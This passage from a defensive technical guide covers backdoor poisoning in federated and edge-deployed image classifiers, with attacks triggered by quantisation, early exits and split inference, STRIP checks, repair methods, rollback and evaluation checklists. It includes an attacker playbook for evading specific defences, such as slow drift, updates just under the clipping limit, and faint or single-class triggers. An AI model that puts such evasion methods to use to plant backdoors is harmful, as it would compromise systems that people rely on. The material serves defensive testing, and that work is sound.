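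QVec also assumes that the quantisation software has not been tampered with. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes how a compromised tool can add a backdoor while it rounds the parameters. The original model is unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the backdoor.

Quantisation can also make an ordinary backdoor harder to detect. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five defences on a CIFAR-10 model and a traffic-sign model. Neural Cleanse detected both backdoors at full precision and neither at 8 bits, while attack success stayed above 99%. The other four defences had already failed at full precision, so only the Neural Cleanse result supports the paper's claim that quantisation defeats all five.

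The cause may be the software rather than the 8-bit parameters. At 8 bits, the search for triggers on CIFAR-10 gave every class the same mask size, 27.9, which suggests it had no useful gradient to follow. In the 4-bit test, the researchers rounded the parameters but kept floating-point arithmetic, and Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model. A defender could likewise search a copy of the 8-bit model that has the rounded parameters but computes in floating point, then try any pattern found on the real 8-bit model.

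### Early exits and split models

A model with early exits has small classifiers attached to some of its hidden layers. If a classifier's confidence is high enough, the model returns its prediction and skips the remaining layers. This saves time on easy images, but the final layer, which most tests examine, may never run.

In *Mind Your Heart*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied backdoors that stay inactive until someone adds early exits to the model. Before the exits were added, the trigger worked at most 1.8% of the time, and neither Neural Cleanse nor STRIP, a check on inputs described below, detected the backdoor. Afterward, the trigger worked between 40.5% and 99.9% of the time, even though the exits had been trained on clean data. Fine-tuning the model before adding the exits didn't help much, as the trigger still worked at least 53.1% of the time once they were added.

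*How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) describes split inference, in which a device runs the first layers and sends the result to a server that runs the rest. *ZORRO* (2025) considers a split in which the device has the first and last layers and the server has those in between, so neither has the complete model. Trigger inversion then requires the server to cooperate, because gradients have to pass through the server's layers.

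The evidence on dishonest servers is mixed. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tested two attacks by the server during training, and both failed. *Dullahan* (2024) alters the server's layers directly and reports that this plants a backdoor. A server can make such a change at any time, so a test before release isn't enough. The device can record the outputs for some test images, then resend those images at random times, mixed with ordinary inputs. If the outputs change, the server has changed something, but this check can miss a backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger.

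### Which version to test

A defender should test the full-precision model and every version that devices run. The full-precision model is easier to search for triggers, but only testing the deployed version shows how the model will behave for users. Pandey and Ye also recommend running defences before quantisation, then validating them on the exact deployed configuration. They mention earlier work on backdoors that pruning activates, so a pruned model needs its own test.

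Suppose a fleet uses an 8-bit model on cameras, a 4-bit model on sensors, and an 8-bit model with three early exits on cars. The defender should test the camera and sensor models at their only output, and the car model at each exit and at its final layer, which makes six outputs in all. Lowering the confidence threshold for leaving early sends more images to the early exits, so the defender should record the threshold with the model and repeat the test if anyone changes it.

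### Checking inputs with STRIP

A device can also look for triggers in the inputs it receives. STRIP, a method from 2019, relies on the fact that a strong trigger often still works when another image covers part of it. The device follows these steps for each input:

1. It blends the input with each of $N$ clean images, which include at least one from every class.
2. It runs the model on all $N$ blends.
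3. It computes the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are.
4. It flags the input if the average is below a threshold set on clean data.

If $y_{ij}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $j$ for blend $i$, and there are $M$ classes, the average entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} y_{ij}\log_2 y_{ij}.$$

A blend of two ordinary signs might get probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes, which gives an entropy of 1.49 bits. If a yellow square makes the model almost certain of "speed limit", the probabilities might be 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which gives an entropy of 0.16 bits. The formula measures how confident each prediction is, not whether the predictions agree. A device could also count how many blends get the same class, which needs no extra passes through the model.

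Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested STRIP with 100 blends per input in *A collaborative deep learning microservice for backdoor defenses in Industrial IoT networks*. STRIP wrongly flagged 0.1% to 1.6% of clean images and missed at most 1.2% of triggered ones. (The paper calls the false alarms "false negatives" and the misses "false positives", the reverse of normal usage.) On traffic signs the false-alarm rate was 0.6%, so a device that reads 10,000 clean signs a day would raise about 60 false alarms.

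The check took an average of 90 ms per input over 1,000 inputs on a desktop PC. An edge board running a larger model would be slower. Based on the training times given earlier, 100 forward passes through a ResNet-18 would take about 1.8 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 5 and 0.2 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 25 metres in 1.8 seconds, so the Pi would be too slow for a car that has to react to signs.

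Ten blends would cut the Pi's delay to about 0.18 seconds, but the average entropy would be less reliable. A device could start with ten and run the other 90 only if the result is close to the threshold. It could also check only answers that would cause a risky action, such as driving past a stop sign. Both shortcuts would need testing.

The checks described earlier that need less computation can't replace STRIP. FLIP's confidence threshold is too weak on its own, and *AdvScan* is designed to detect adversarial examples. HTell and DFBScanner inspect the model, so a device would run them when it receives a new version rather than on every input.

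STRIP works poorly against triggers that affect only one source class, as Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If the yellow square works only on stop signs, blending a stop sign with another image reveals little when the result no longer looks like a stop sign. A trigger that faintly tints the whole picture may also disappear in the blend.

### CoDefend: detection on the device, repair at the edge

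CoDefend, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, uses STRIP to detect triggered inputs on the device and leaves the heavier work to an edge server. The device sends any triggered inputs it finds to the server, along with a set of clean images. The server learns to add the trigger to clean images by training a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to convert images from one set into the style of the other. It then retrains the model on the resulting images with their correct labels.

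With 500 clean and 500 triggered images, the repair cut attack success from 100% to between 1.7% and 3.5% on four datasets. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.1 percentage points. The server trained the CycleGAN for 200 epochs and the repaired model for 100, which would be far too much computation for most devices.

Collecting triggered images is likely to be harder in practice than in the detection test, where half of the images had a trigger. If only one in 1,000 has one and STRIP wrongly flags 0.6% of the rest, there are six false alarms for every real trigger. Of 500 flagged images, about 71 would contain the trigger, and the CycleGAN might learn little about it. Someone should review the flagged images before the server uses them. The device also has to send its owner's images to the server, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

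### Repair without knowing the trigger

Other repair methods need only clean data:

- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on clean images in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. One version, FT-SAM, looks for parameters where small changes hardly affect the loss.
- **Fine-pruning** removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, then fine-tunes the rest to recover accuracy.
- **Distillation** trains the model to imitate a cleaner teacher. In the version called NAD, the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model.

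*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) explains that fine-tuning and pruning are difficult with little data because they use a few clean images to guide changes to a very large number of parameters. It instead proposes a lighter method that purifies the features a triggered input produces inside the model.

*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines selective training with distillation. It scores how much each neuron contributes to the model's predictions on clean images. It then keeps 60% of the neurons, including all the most important ones, and fills the remaining places by trying random selections of neurons and comparing their accuracy. Finally, it trains the model on clean data with the other 40% switched off.

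This training reduces accuracy, so CL-Guard next uses two networks that share their feature layers but have separate classifiers. The smaller network uses only the selected weights, and the other uses all of them. Both train on the labels and on each other's outputs, and CL-Guard repeatedly updates which weights the smaller network uses. The defender keeps the smaller network.

The tests covered 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on Tiny-ImageNet. Each method had 10% of the clean training data, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. The result cells give average attack success, then clean accuracy. The times are estimates for CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-18, assuming 50 passes through the data in each training stage.

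| Repair | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Raspberry Pi 5 | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 23.2%, 92.8% | 37.8%, 52.6% | 5 hours | 25 min |
| Distillation (NAD) | 25.3%, 91.9% | 25.6%, 49.0% | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| FT-SAM | 8.0%, 92.8% | 33.5%, 49.7% | 9 hours | 50 min |
| CL-Guard | 2.6%, 92.5% | 2.1%, 52.5% | Over 9 hours | Over 50 min |

Plain fine-tuning would take about as long as fine-pruning. CL-Guard works more consistently across attacks. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning reduced the success rate of the original BadNets attack to 1.0% but left TrojanNet's at 87.9%. After CL-Guard, no attack succeeded more than 7.7% of the time. But on Tiny-ImageNet, CL-Guard lowered accuracy on clean images by almost five percentage points on average.

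These repairs should run on an edge or cloud server if it has enough clean data. A Jetson could also run one overnight, but few nodes can spare 5,000 clean images that cover every class. Xiao and colleagues tested models trained in one place. If a node has only ten images of warning signs, CL-Guard may misidentify the neurons used to recognise them and switch off some that the model needs. After any repair, the defender should quantise the model again, add any early exits and repeat the tests.

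### When a backdoor turns up

The response should begin before anyone tries to repair the model, because a repair can destroy evidence:

1. Stop distributing the model, and switch devices to an earlier version or a safe fallback.
2. Save the model, its deployed versions, any triggered inputs and the training records.
3. Check which versions have the backdoor and which devices run them.
4. Choose an earlier model from before the attack.
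5. Exclude suspected nodes while the investigation continues.
6. Retrain from the earlier model, or try to remove the attack's effect from the current one.
7. Test every version again, then release it to a few devices first.

How much of this is possible depends on what the server saved. The sizes below assume 50 nodes per round and a 45 MB model.

| Record | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model every 20 rounds | 45 MB each | Return to an earlier model |
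| Shared model from every recent round | 900 MB per 20 rounds | Find when the backdoor appeared |
| Participants in each round | A few kilobytes | List possible attackers |
| Every individual update | 2.25 GB per round | Find the responsible node |
| 28 measurements per update, as in FedMAST | 6 KB per round | Repeat some of the screening |
| Settings, tool versions and a hash of each released version | A few kilobytes | Find affected devices |

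### A rollback example

Suppose a server saves the shared model every 20 rounds. At round 200, the operator learns that malware took over some nodes, but can only tell from the logs that this happened between rounds 87 and 112. The last model saved before that period is from round 80, so returning to it discards 120 rounds of training.

The operator could save 20 rounds by using the model from round 100. But if the takeover was equally likely in each of the 26 possible rounds, there is a 54% chance that it happened by round 100. If the trigger is known, the operator can test the saved models on 200 triggered images:

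| Saved model | Triggered images assigned to the target class |
|---|---|
| Round 80 | 2 |
| Round 100 | 6 |
| Round 120 | 82 |
| Round 140 | 176 |

The backdoor clearly grew between rounds 100 and 120. The difference between two and six images could easily be chance, so the operator can't tell from this test whether round 100 is clean. Rolling back to round 80 is safer. If a round takes 30 minutes, retraining takes 60 hours from round 80 and 50 from round 100, and the ten extra hours are worth it to avoid a possible second rollback. If the trigger is unknown, the operator can't run this test and has to rely on the dates.

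The operator also needs a saved model from before the takeover. A server that keeps only the last five models would have those from rounds 120 to 200, all saved after the takeover, so it would have to repair a backdoored model or start again.

In peer-to-peer training, each node has to save its own models. The seven models from rounds 80 to 200 take up 315 MB. The nodes also have to roll back together, because a node that keeps its backdoored model will pass the backdoor on to its neighbours again.

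### Why subtracting an update isn't enough

A server that has saved individual updates can undo the malicious ones exactly by subtracting them, but only if no further training has taken place. Honest nodes in later rounds start from the altered model, so their updates depend on the attack too.

Suppose an attack raises a parameter by 0.5, and honest training then removes a tenth of the remaining increase in each round. After ten rounds, 0.17 of the increase is left. If the server now subtracts the original 0.5, the parameter ends up 0.33 too low. Methods that "unlearn" a node's contribution have to correct for the effects of later training. Retraining from a clean saved model without the suspected nodes avoids the problem, but takes longer.

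### Finding the responsible nodes

If the server has the individual updates and knows the trigger, it can apply each update separately to the model its sender started from and test the result on triggered images. For 50 updates and 200 images, this takes 10,000 forward passes, or about three minutes even on a Raspberry Pi 5. A careful attacker may spread the backdoor over many rounds, so the server should compare the nodes by the average effect of their updates over all the rounds they joined.

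Under secure aggregation, the server can't run this test or subtract one node's update, because it only has the sums of the nodes' updates. It can still return to an earlier model and see who took part in each round. But models saved every 20 rounds are too far apart to trace the backdoor to a node. If the server picks 50 of 1,000 nodes at random each round, about 640 will have taken part at least once between rounds 100 and 120. If it keeps the model from every round, it may find a round in which the backdoor suddenly grew, which narrows the suspects to the 50 nodes that took part. Several such rounds can narrow the list further, as described earlier, but a slow attack may never cause a visible jump.

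The commitments in RoFL could help preserve more evidence. Each node could store its recent updates, and after an incident the server could ask suspected nodes for theirs and check them against the commitments. This would expose the updates of honest suspected nodes to the server, so the nodes would have to agree to the rule before training starts. A refusal or a lost file could justify excluding a node until someone has inspected it, though neither would prove that the node took part in the attack.

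## Testing whether the defence works

A published result shows how a defence performed in one simulated system, but a defender needs to know whether it will work in their own. The test should therefore copy the real system as closely as possible. The defender should write down the test conditions and pass thresholds before seeing any results, because it is easy to find a setting in which a favoured defence looks good.

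### Fixing the conditions

The table gives example settings for two systems.

| Condition | Keyboard app on a million phones | 50 factory gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | One server | Five edge servers under a cloud server |
| What the defender sees | Only the sum of the updates | Individual updates at each edge server |
| Compromised nodes | 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, then many fake accounts | 1, 5 and 10 gateways |
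| Their position | Random | Random, then concentrated at one edge server |
| Participation | A few thousand phones per round | Every gateway in every round |
| Data | Split by user | Split by site |
| Hardware | The slowest supported phone | The actual gateway |

Researchers often test defences under easy conditions. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning. About half used data spread evenly across devices, and around 30% tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which many attacks fail even without a defence. Only 24% tested a setting in which a few devices from a large population take part in each round.

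### A run without an attack

The first test has no compromised nodes, so every rejection is a false rejection. The defender trains once with the defence and once without it, using the same data split and the same sequence of selected nodes, and compares clean accuracy.

*BackFed*, which tests 14 attacks and 17 defences under common settings, shows why both numbers matter. In rounds without an attacker, FLAME rejected 39.3% of honest updates, yet clean accuracy on handwritten characters was 72.6%, only about two points below plain averaging. Another defence, BackdoorIndicator, rejected 99.1%. Multi-Krum rejected none, but only because the benchmark supplied the number of malicious updates in each round. That number isn't available to a real server, so the defender should choose a value in advance and keep it fixed.

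The model from the run without a defence is also useful for checking triggers. IBA beat every defence on CIFAR-10 in *BackDFL*, but in *BackFed* its optimised trigger already fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any node had sent a poisoned update. A defender should therefore report how often each trigger fools the honestly trained model alongside the attack success rate.

### Runs with standard attacks

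Testing a defence against an attack that fails anyway doesn't show that the defence works. In *BackFed*, the distributed backdoor attack succeeded 0.2% of the time on handwritten characters under plain averaging, which has no defence, so a similar rate under a defence isn't evidence that the defence stopped the attack.

The timing of the attack matters as much as its type. Some earlier studies let attackers attack once with enlarged updates, while others let them attack at fixed intervals or in every round for a while. In the benchmark's main CIFAR-10 tests, ten of the 100 nodes are compromised, and the server picks ten nodes at random each round. The attack lasts 300 rounds and is followed by 300 honest rounds. The table shows results when the trigger is a fixed patch. The last column comes from separate training on handwritten characters without an attack.

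| Rule | Attack success, last 30 attack rounds | Highest attack success | Rounds above 50% afterwards | Attack success, one round of enlarged updates | Clean accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 | 99.4% | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 | 0.8% | 70.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 | 75.8% | 68.2% |
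| RLR | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 | 0.0% | 27.9% |

Trimmed mean stopped the single strike but did worse than plain averaging against the long attack, and Krum did the opposite. RLR reverses the change to a parameter when too few nodes agree on its direction. Under RLR, the backdoor's success rate peaked at 100% and was above 50% for 97 rounds after the attack, although the result in the first column looks good. RLR also ruined the model for handwritten characters.

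Errors in the code can also determine the result of a comparison. According to *BackFed*, the published code for A3FL limited pixel values incorrectly, and correcting this weakened the attack significantly. The code for 3DFed contained a mistake that made the DeepSight defence much worse at detecting malicious updates. Before the main test, a defender should check that the defence stops an attack it is known to stop and that the trigger is added to the image before any rescaling.

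### An attacker who knows the defence

Khan and colleagues found that about 40% of the defence papers relied on simple attacks, such as swapping labels or sending random noise. They recommend testing each defence with an attack tailored to it, and wrote one for FLDetector, which looks for nodes whose updates don't match their past behaviour. Their experiments used attacks that lower overall accuracy, but the advice applies equally to backdoors.

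The person who plays the attacker should get the defence's code and thresholds. The weaknesses described in earlier sections suggest where to start:

| Defence | What the attacker should try |
|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Updates just under the limit, in as many rounds as possible |
| Screening by distance or direction | A training penalty for differing from honest updates; slow drift over many rounds |
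| Records of past behaviour | A long honest period before the attack; a return under a new identity |
| Trigger inversion | A faint tint, a natural trigger, or a trigger that affects only one class |
| Votes and shared findings | False reports, copied patterns and control of most of one node's neighbours |

The attacker also needs as much time for tuning as the defender had. In *SoK*, a review of distributed backdoor attacks with new experiments, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) compared versions of an attack on small image networks. When compromised nodes trained for two local epochs per round, one version was up to 56 percentage points less successful than another. The weaker version caught up when the researchers chose the best setting for each.

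### The average node and the worst node

Suppose 40 honest cars train peer-to-peer, and a defender compares two defences by applying the trigger to each car's own model.

| | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success at 38 cars | 1% | 6% |
| Attack success at the other two cars | 97% | 6% |
| Average | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Worst car | 97% | 6% |

X is slightly better on average, but under X two cars will misread almost every stop sign with a yellow square on it. The attacker may well know which two, since they are probably its neighbours.

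Averaging over repeated runs can also hide this problem. If the attack takes over different cars in each of five runs, a car that was hit once has an average of about 20%. The defender should find the worst car in each run, then compare the runs. Measurement error also tends to raise the worst result. If all 40 cars had a true rate of 6% and the defender tested each on 200 triggered images, the highest measured rate would typically be about 10%.

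A single server sends every node the same model, but that model works badly for a node if the defence keeps rejecting its unusual data, as in the example of node D. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warned of such rejections, yet only 4% of the papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed evaluated nodes separately. A defender should report clean accuracy for the worst-served node and for each class, and the number of false rejections for each node.

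### Persistence, repeated runs and costs

A backdoor that disappears soon after the attacker leaves does less harm than one that stays for months. Of the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues examined, 12 didn't report what happened once only honest nodes were training. The defender should keep training for at least 100 honest rounds and publish the whole curve of the attack's success rate. Counting the rounds above 50%, as the table from *BackFed* does, is a poor substitute when the attack barely reached 50% in the first place. One attack with rare inputs peaked at 50.5% and was recorded as lasting zero rounds, although it may have faded very slowly.

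Results from the final round alone are also unreliable. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the mean and standard deviation over the last 10% of rounds. The highest value belongs in the report too, as FLIP's uneven results against LP showed.

Defenders have to repeat the test with different random data splits, starting models and selections of nodes. Lian and colleagues found that some attacks either planted the backdoor or failed, with little in between. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five on average, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all miss it. It takes 14 runs to bring that below 5%. A defender who can't do 14 runs for every candidate defence could use five to eliminate the weak ones and do the other nine only for the final choice.

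Testers should measure time and memory on the slowest real device while it runs the deployed system's other software. The main figures are the longest round time, peak memory, traffic per round and, for battery-powered nodes, energy use. The share of honest nodes that miss the server's deadline is also worth recording, because a simulation on fast GPUs would not show it. *BackFed* reports aggregation times of 0.33 to 0.58 seconds, but these cover only the server's work.

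### A split trigger or more attackers?

Many defence papers test against the distributed backdoor attack, which splits the trigger among the compromised nodes. Its inventors reported that it was stronger and lasted longer than an attack by one node with the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues point out that the distributed attack also uses more attackers, so the comparison changes two things at once. None of the 19 studies compared a split trigger with a whole trigger used by the same number of attackers.

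Their own comparison used 100 nodes with uneven data, ten nodes per round, and a trigger made of four thin bars. The table shows their reconstruction of the original test on CIFAR-10, in which attackers sent enlarged updates in separate rounds.

| Attackers | Trigger | Attack success after 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One, attacking once | Whole | Baseline |
| Four, attacking once each | One piece each | 8.5 points above baseline |
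| Four, attacking once each | Whole | 22.8 points above baseline |
| One, attacking four times | Whole | Within 6.1 points of the row above |

The advantage came from the four malicious updates, and splitting the trigger weakened the backdoor here. In the wider set of tests, adding attackers raised the success rate in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally.

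Splitting did help when the pieces were far apart. On CIFAR-10, after 100 honest rounds, the split version was 9.6 points behind the whole trigger when the bars were close together, as in the original attack, but 16.6 points ahead when there was one bar in each corner of the image. After a repair based on Neural Cleanse, it still had 58.4% attack success, compared with 35.4% for the whole trigger.

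Testing a defence with only the whole trigger could miss a piece that works on its own. In models trained on a split trigger, the best single piece typically worked 86% as often as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. None of 15 papers that used the distributed attack as a benchmark tested the pieces separately. Lian and colleagues did test them separately after repairing their models, and found no piece that still worked where the whole trigger had stopped working, so the risk of missing a working piece is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

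The main result is convincing because it held in every run, with five runs per setting, but it covers only patches on images and plain federated averaging. The researchers added 365 of the 875 runs, including those with the bars in the corners, after they knew the main results, and they describe these as exploratory.

### How many nodes can an attacker control?

The share of compromised nodes may affect a test's result more than any other setting, and researchers disagree about what share is realistic. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that most studies assumed far too many compromised nodes. Earlier work on attacks that lower accuracy had assumed 20% to 50%. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, even 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered at most 0.1% realistic for an attacker who can only alter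 data, and at most 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and alters the updates. Buying phones for an attack would cost about $25 each, not including the engineers' pay.

They concluded that federated learning is highly robust at such shares, even with plain averaging. But in their own experiments, accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of nodes sent altered updates. Simple defences did much better, and in most settings kept the loss below one percentage point with 1% of nodes compromised. These experiments tested attacks that reduce overall accuracy, so they don't show that a backdoor would fail too.

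Even if only a small share of phones are compromised, some can still take part in almost every round. Google's Japanese keyboard model used 6,500 phones per round, so if 0.1% of phones were compromised, an average round would include six or seven of them. At 0.01%, nearly half of the rounds would still include at least one.

Another objection is that an attacker needn't break into anyone's phone. *MPAF* (2022) argues that fake nodes are far cheaper, since one computer can emulate many phones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) puts the price of 179 fake nodes at $179. That many nodes would make up 5% of a system with 3,400 honest ones. Under norm clipping, the 179 fake nodes lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, while 850 lowered it by 7.5. Both papers measure lost accuracy, not backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that a working system already keeps out fake accounts. The objection's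 force therefore depends on how hard it is to register a node, which an operator can check.

Chen and colleagues take a middle position. They consider it realistic for 1% to 10% of nodes to be compromised, provided the server selects nodes at random and attackers don't enlarge their updates. Under these conditions, they found attacks less stable and more dependent on the dataset than in idealised tests. However, they understate the chance of an attack in five consecutive rounds. They put it at 0.001% when the server picks a tenth of the nodes each round, but that is the chance that one particular node is picked all five times. If ten of 100 nodes are compromised, the chance that every round includes at least one of them is about 14%.

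A backdoor can work even when compromised nodes are selected at random and send updates of ordinary size. In one such test by Lian and colleagues, four of 100 nodes were compromised, and the backdoor worked 71.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 despite clipping and added noise. But the attackers trained three times as long as honest nodes, which a strict deadline might prevent.

All of this evidence comes from simulated attacks, not documented cases in deployed systems, so it can't show how often anyone attempts a backdoor, and a successful one could go unnoticed. Many operators would have little protection by default. Of 14 federated learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues list, only three come with aggregation rules designed to resist poisoning.

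It makes sense to test a range of shares and report at which shares the defence fails. The dispute hardly matters for small networks, such as the 50 factory gateways.

### Acceptance checklist

A defender should reject the defence, or restrict where it is used, if any result misses the limit set beforehand.

| Check | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Give the defence only the information it will have in use | It needs individual updates, clean data or attacker counts that the real system doesn't provide |
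| Run each attack without the defence | The attack is too weak to test anything |
| Apply each trigger to a model trained only by honest nodes | The trigger works without a backdoor, so screening can't stop it |
| Compare clean accuracy with and without the defence when nobody attacks | The defence itself damages the model |
| List false rejections by node | The defence keeps excluding the same honest nodes |
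| Measure clean accuracy for the worst-served node and each class | A good average hides users for whom the model fails |
| Measure attack success at the worst node in each run | A low average hides a few fully compromised nodes |
| Test both a single enlarged update and small updates over many rounds | The defence stops only one of the two |
| Raise the share of compromised nodes and concentrate them in one place | The defence collapses above some share or where attackers outnumber honest nodes locally |
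| Give the attacker the code, the thresholds and time to tune | The defence works only while it is secret |
| Try natural triggers, rare inputs and triggers for a single class | The defence recognises only small patches |
| Test a split trigger piece by piece, with the pieces close together and far apart | One piece still works although the whole trigger seems blocked |
| Continue for at least 100 honest rounds after the attack | The backdoor stays or comes back |
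| Repeat the final test 14 times and report the worst run | The defence occasionally fails completely |
| Measure the longest round, peak memory, traffic and energy on the slowest device | Honest nodes crash, run out of power or miss the deadline |
| Repeat the trigger tests on every version that devices will run | Rounding, pruning or early exits activate a backdoor |
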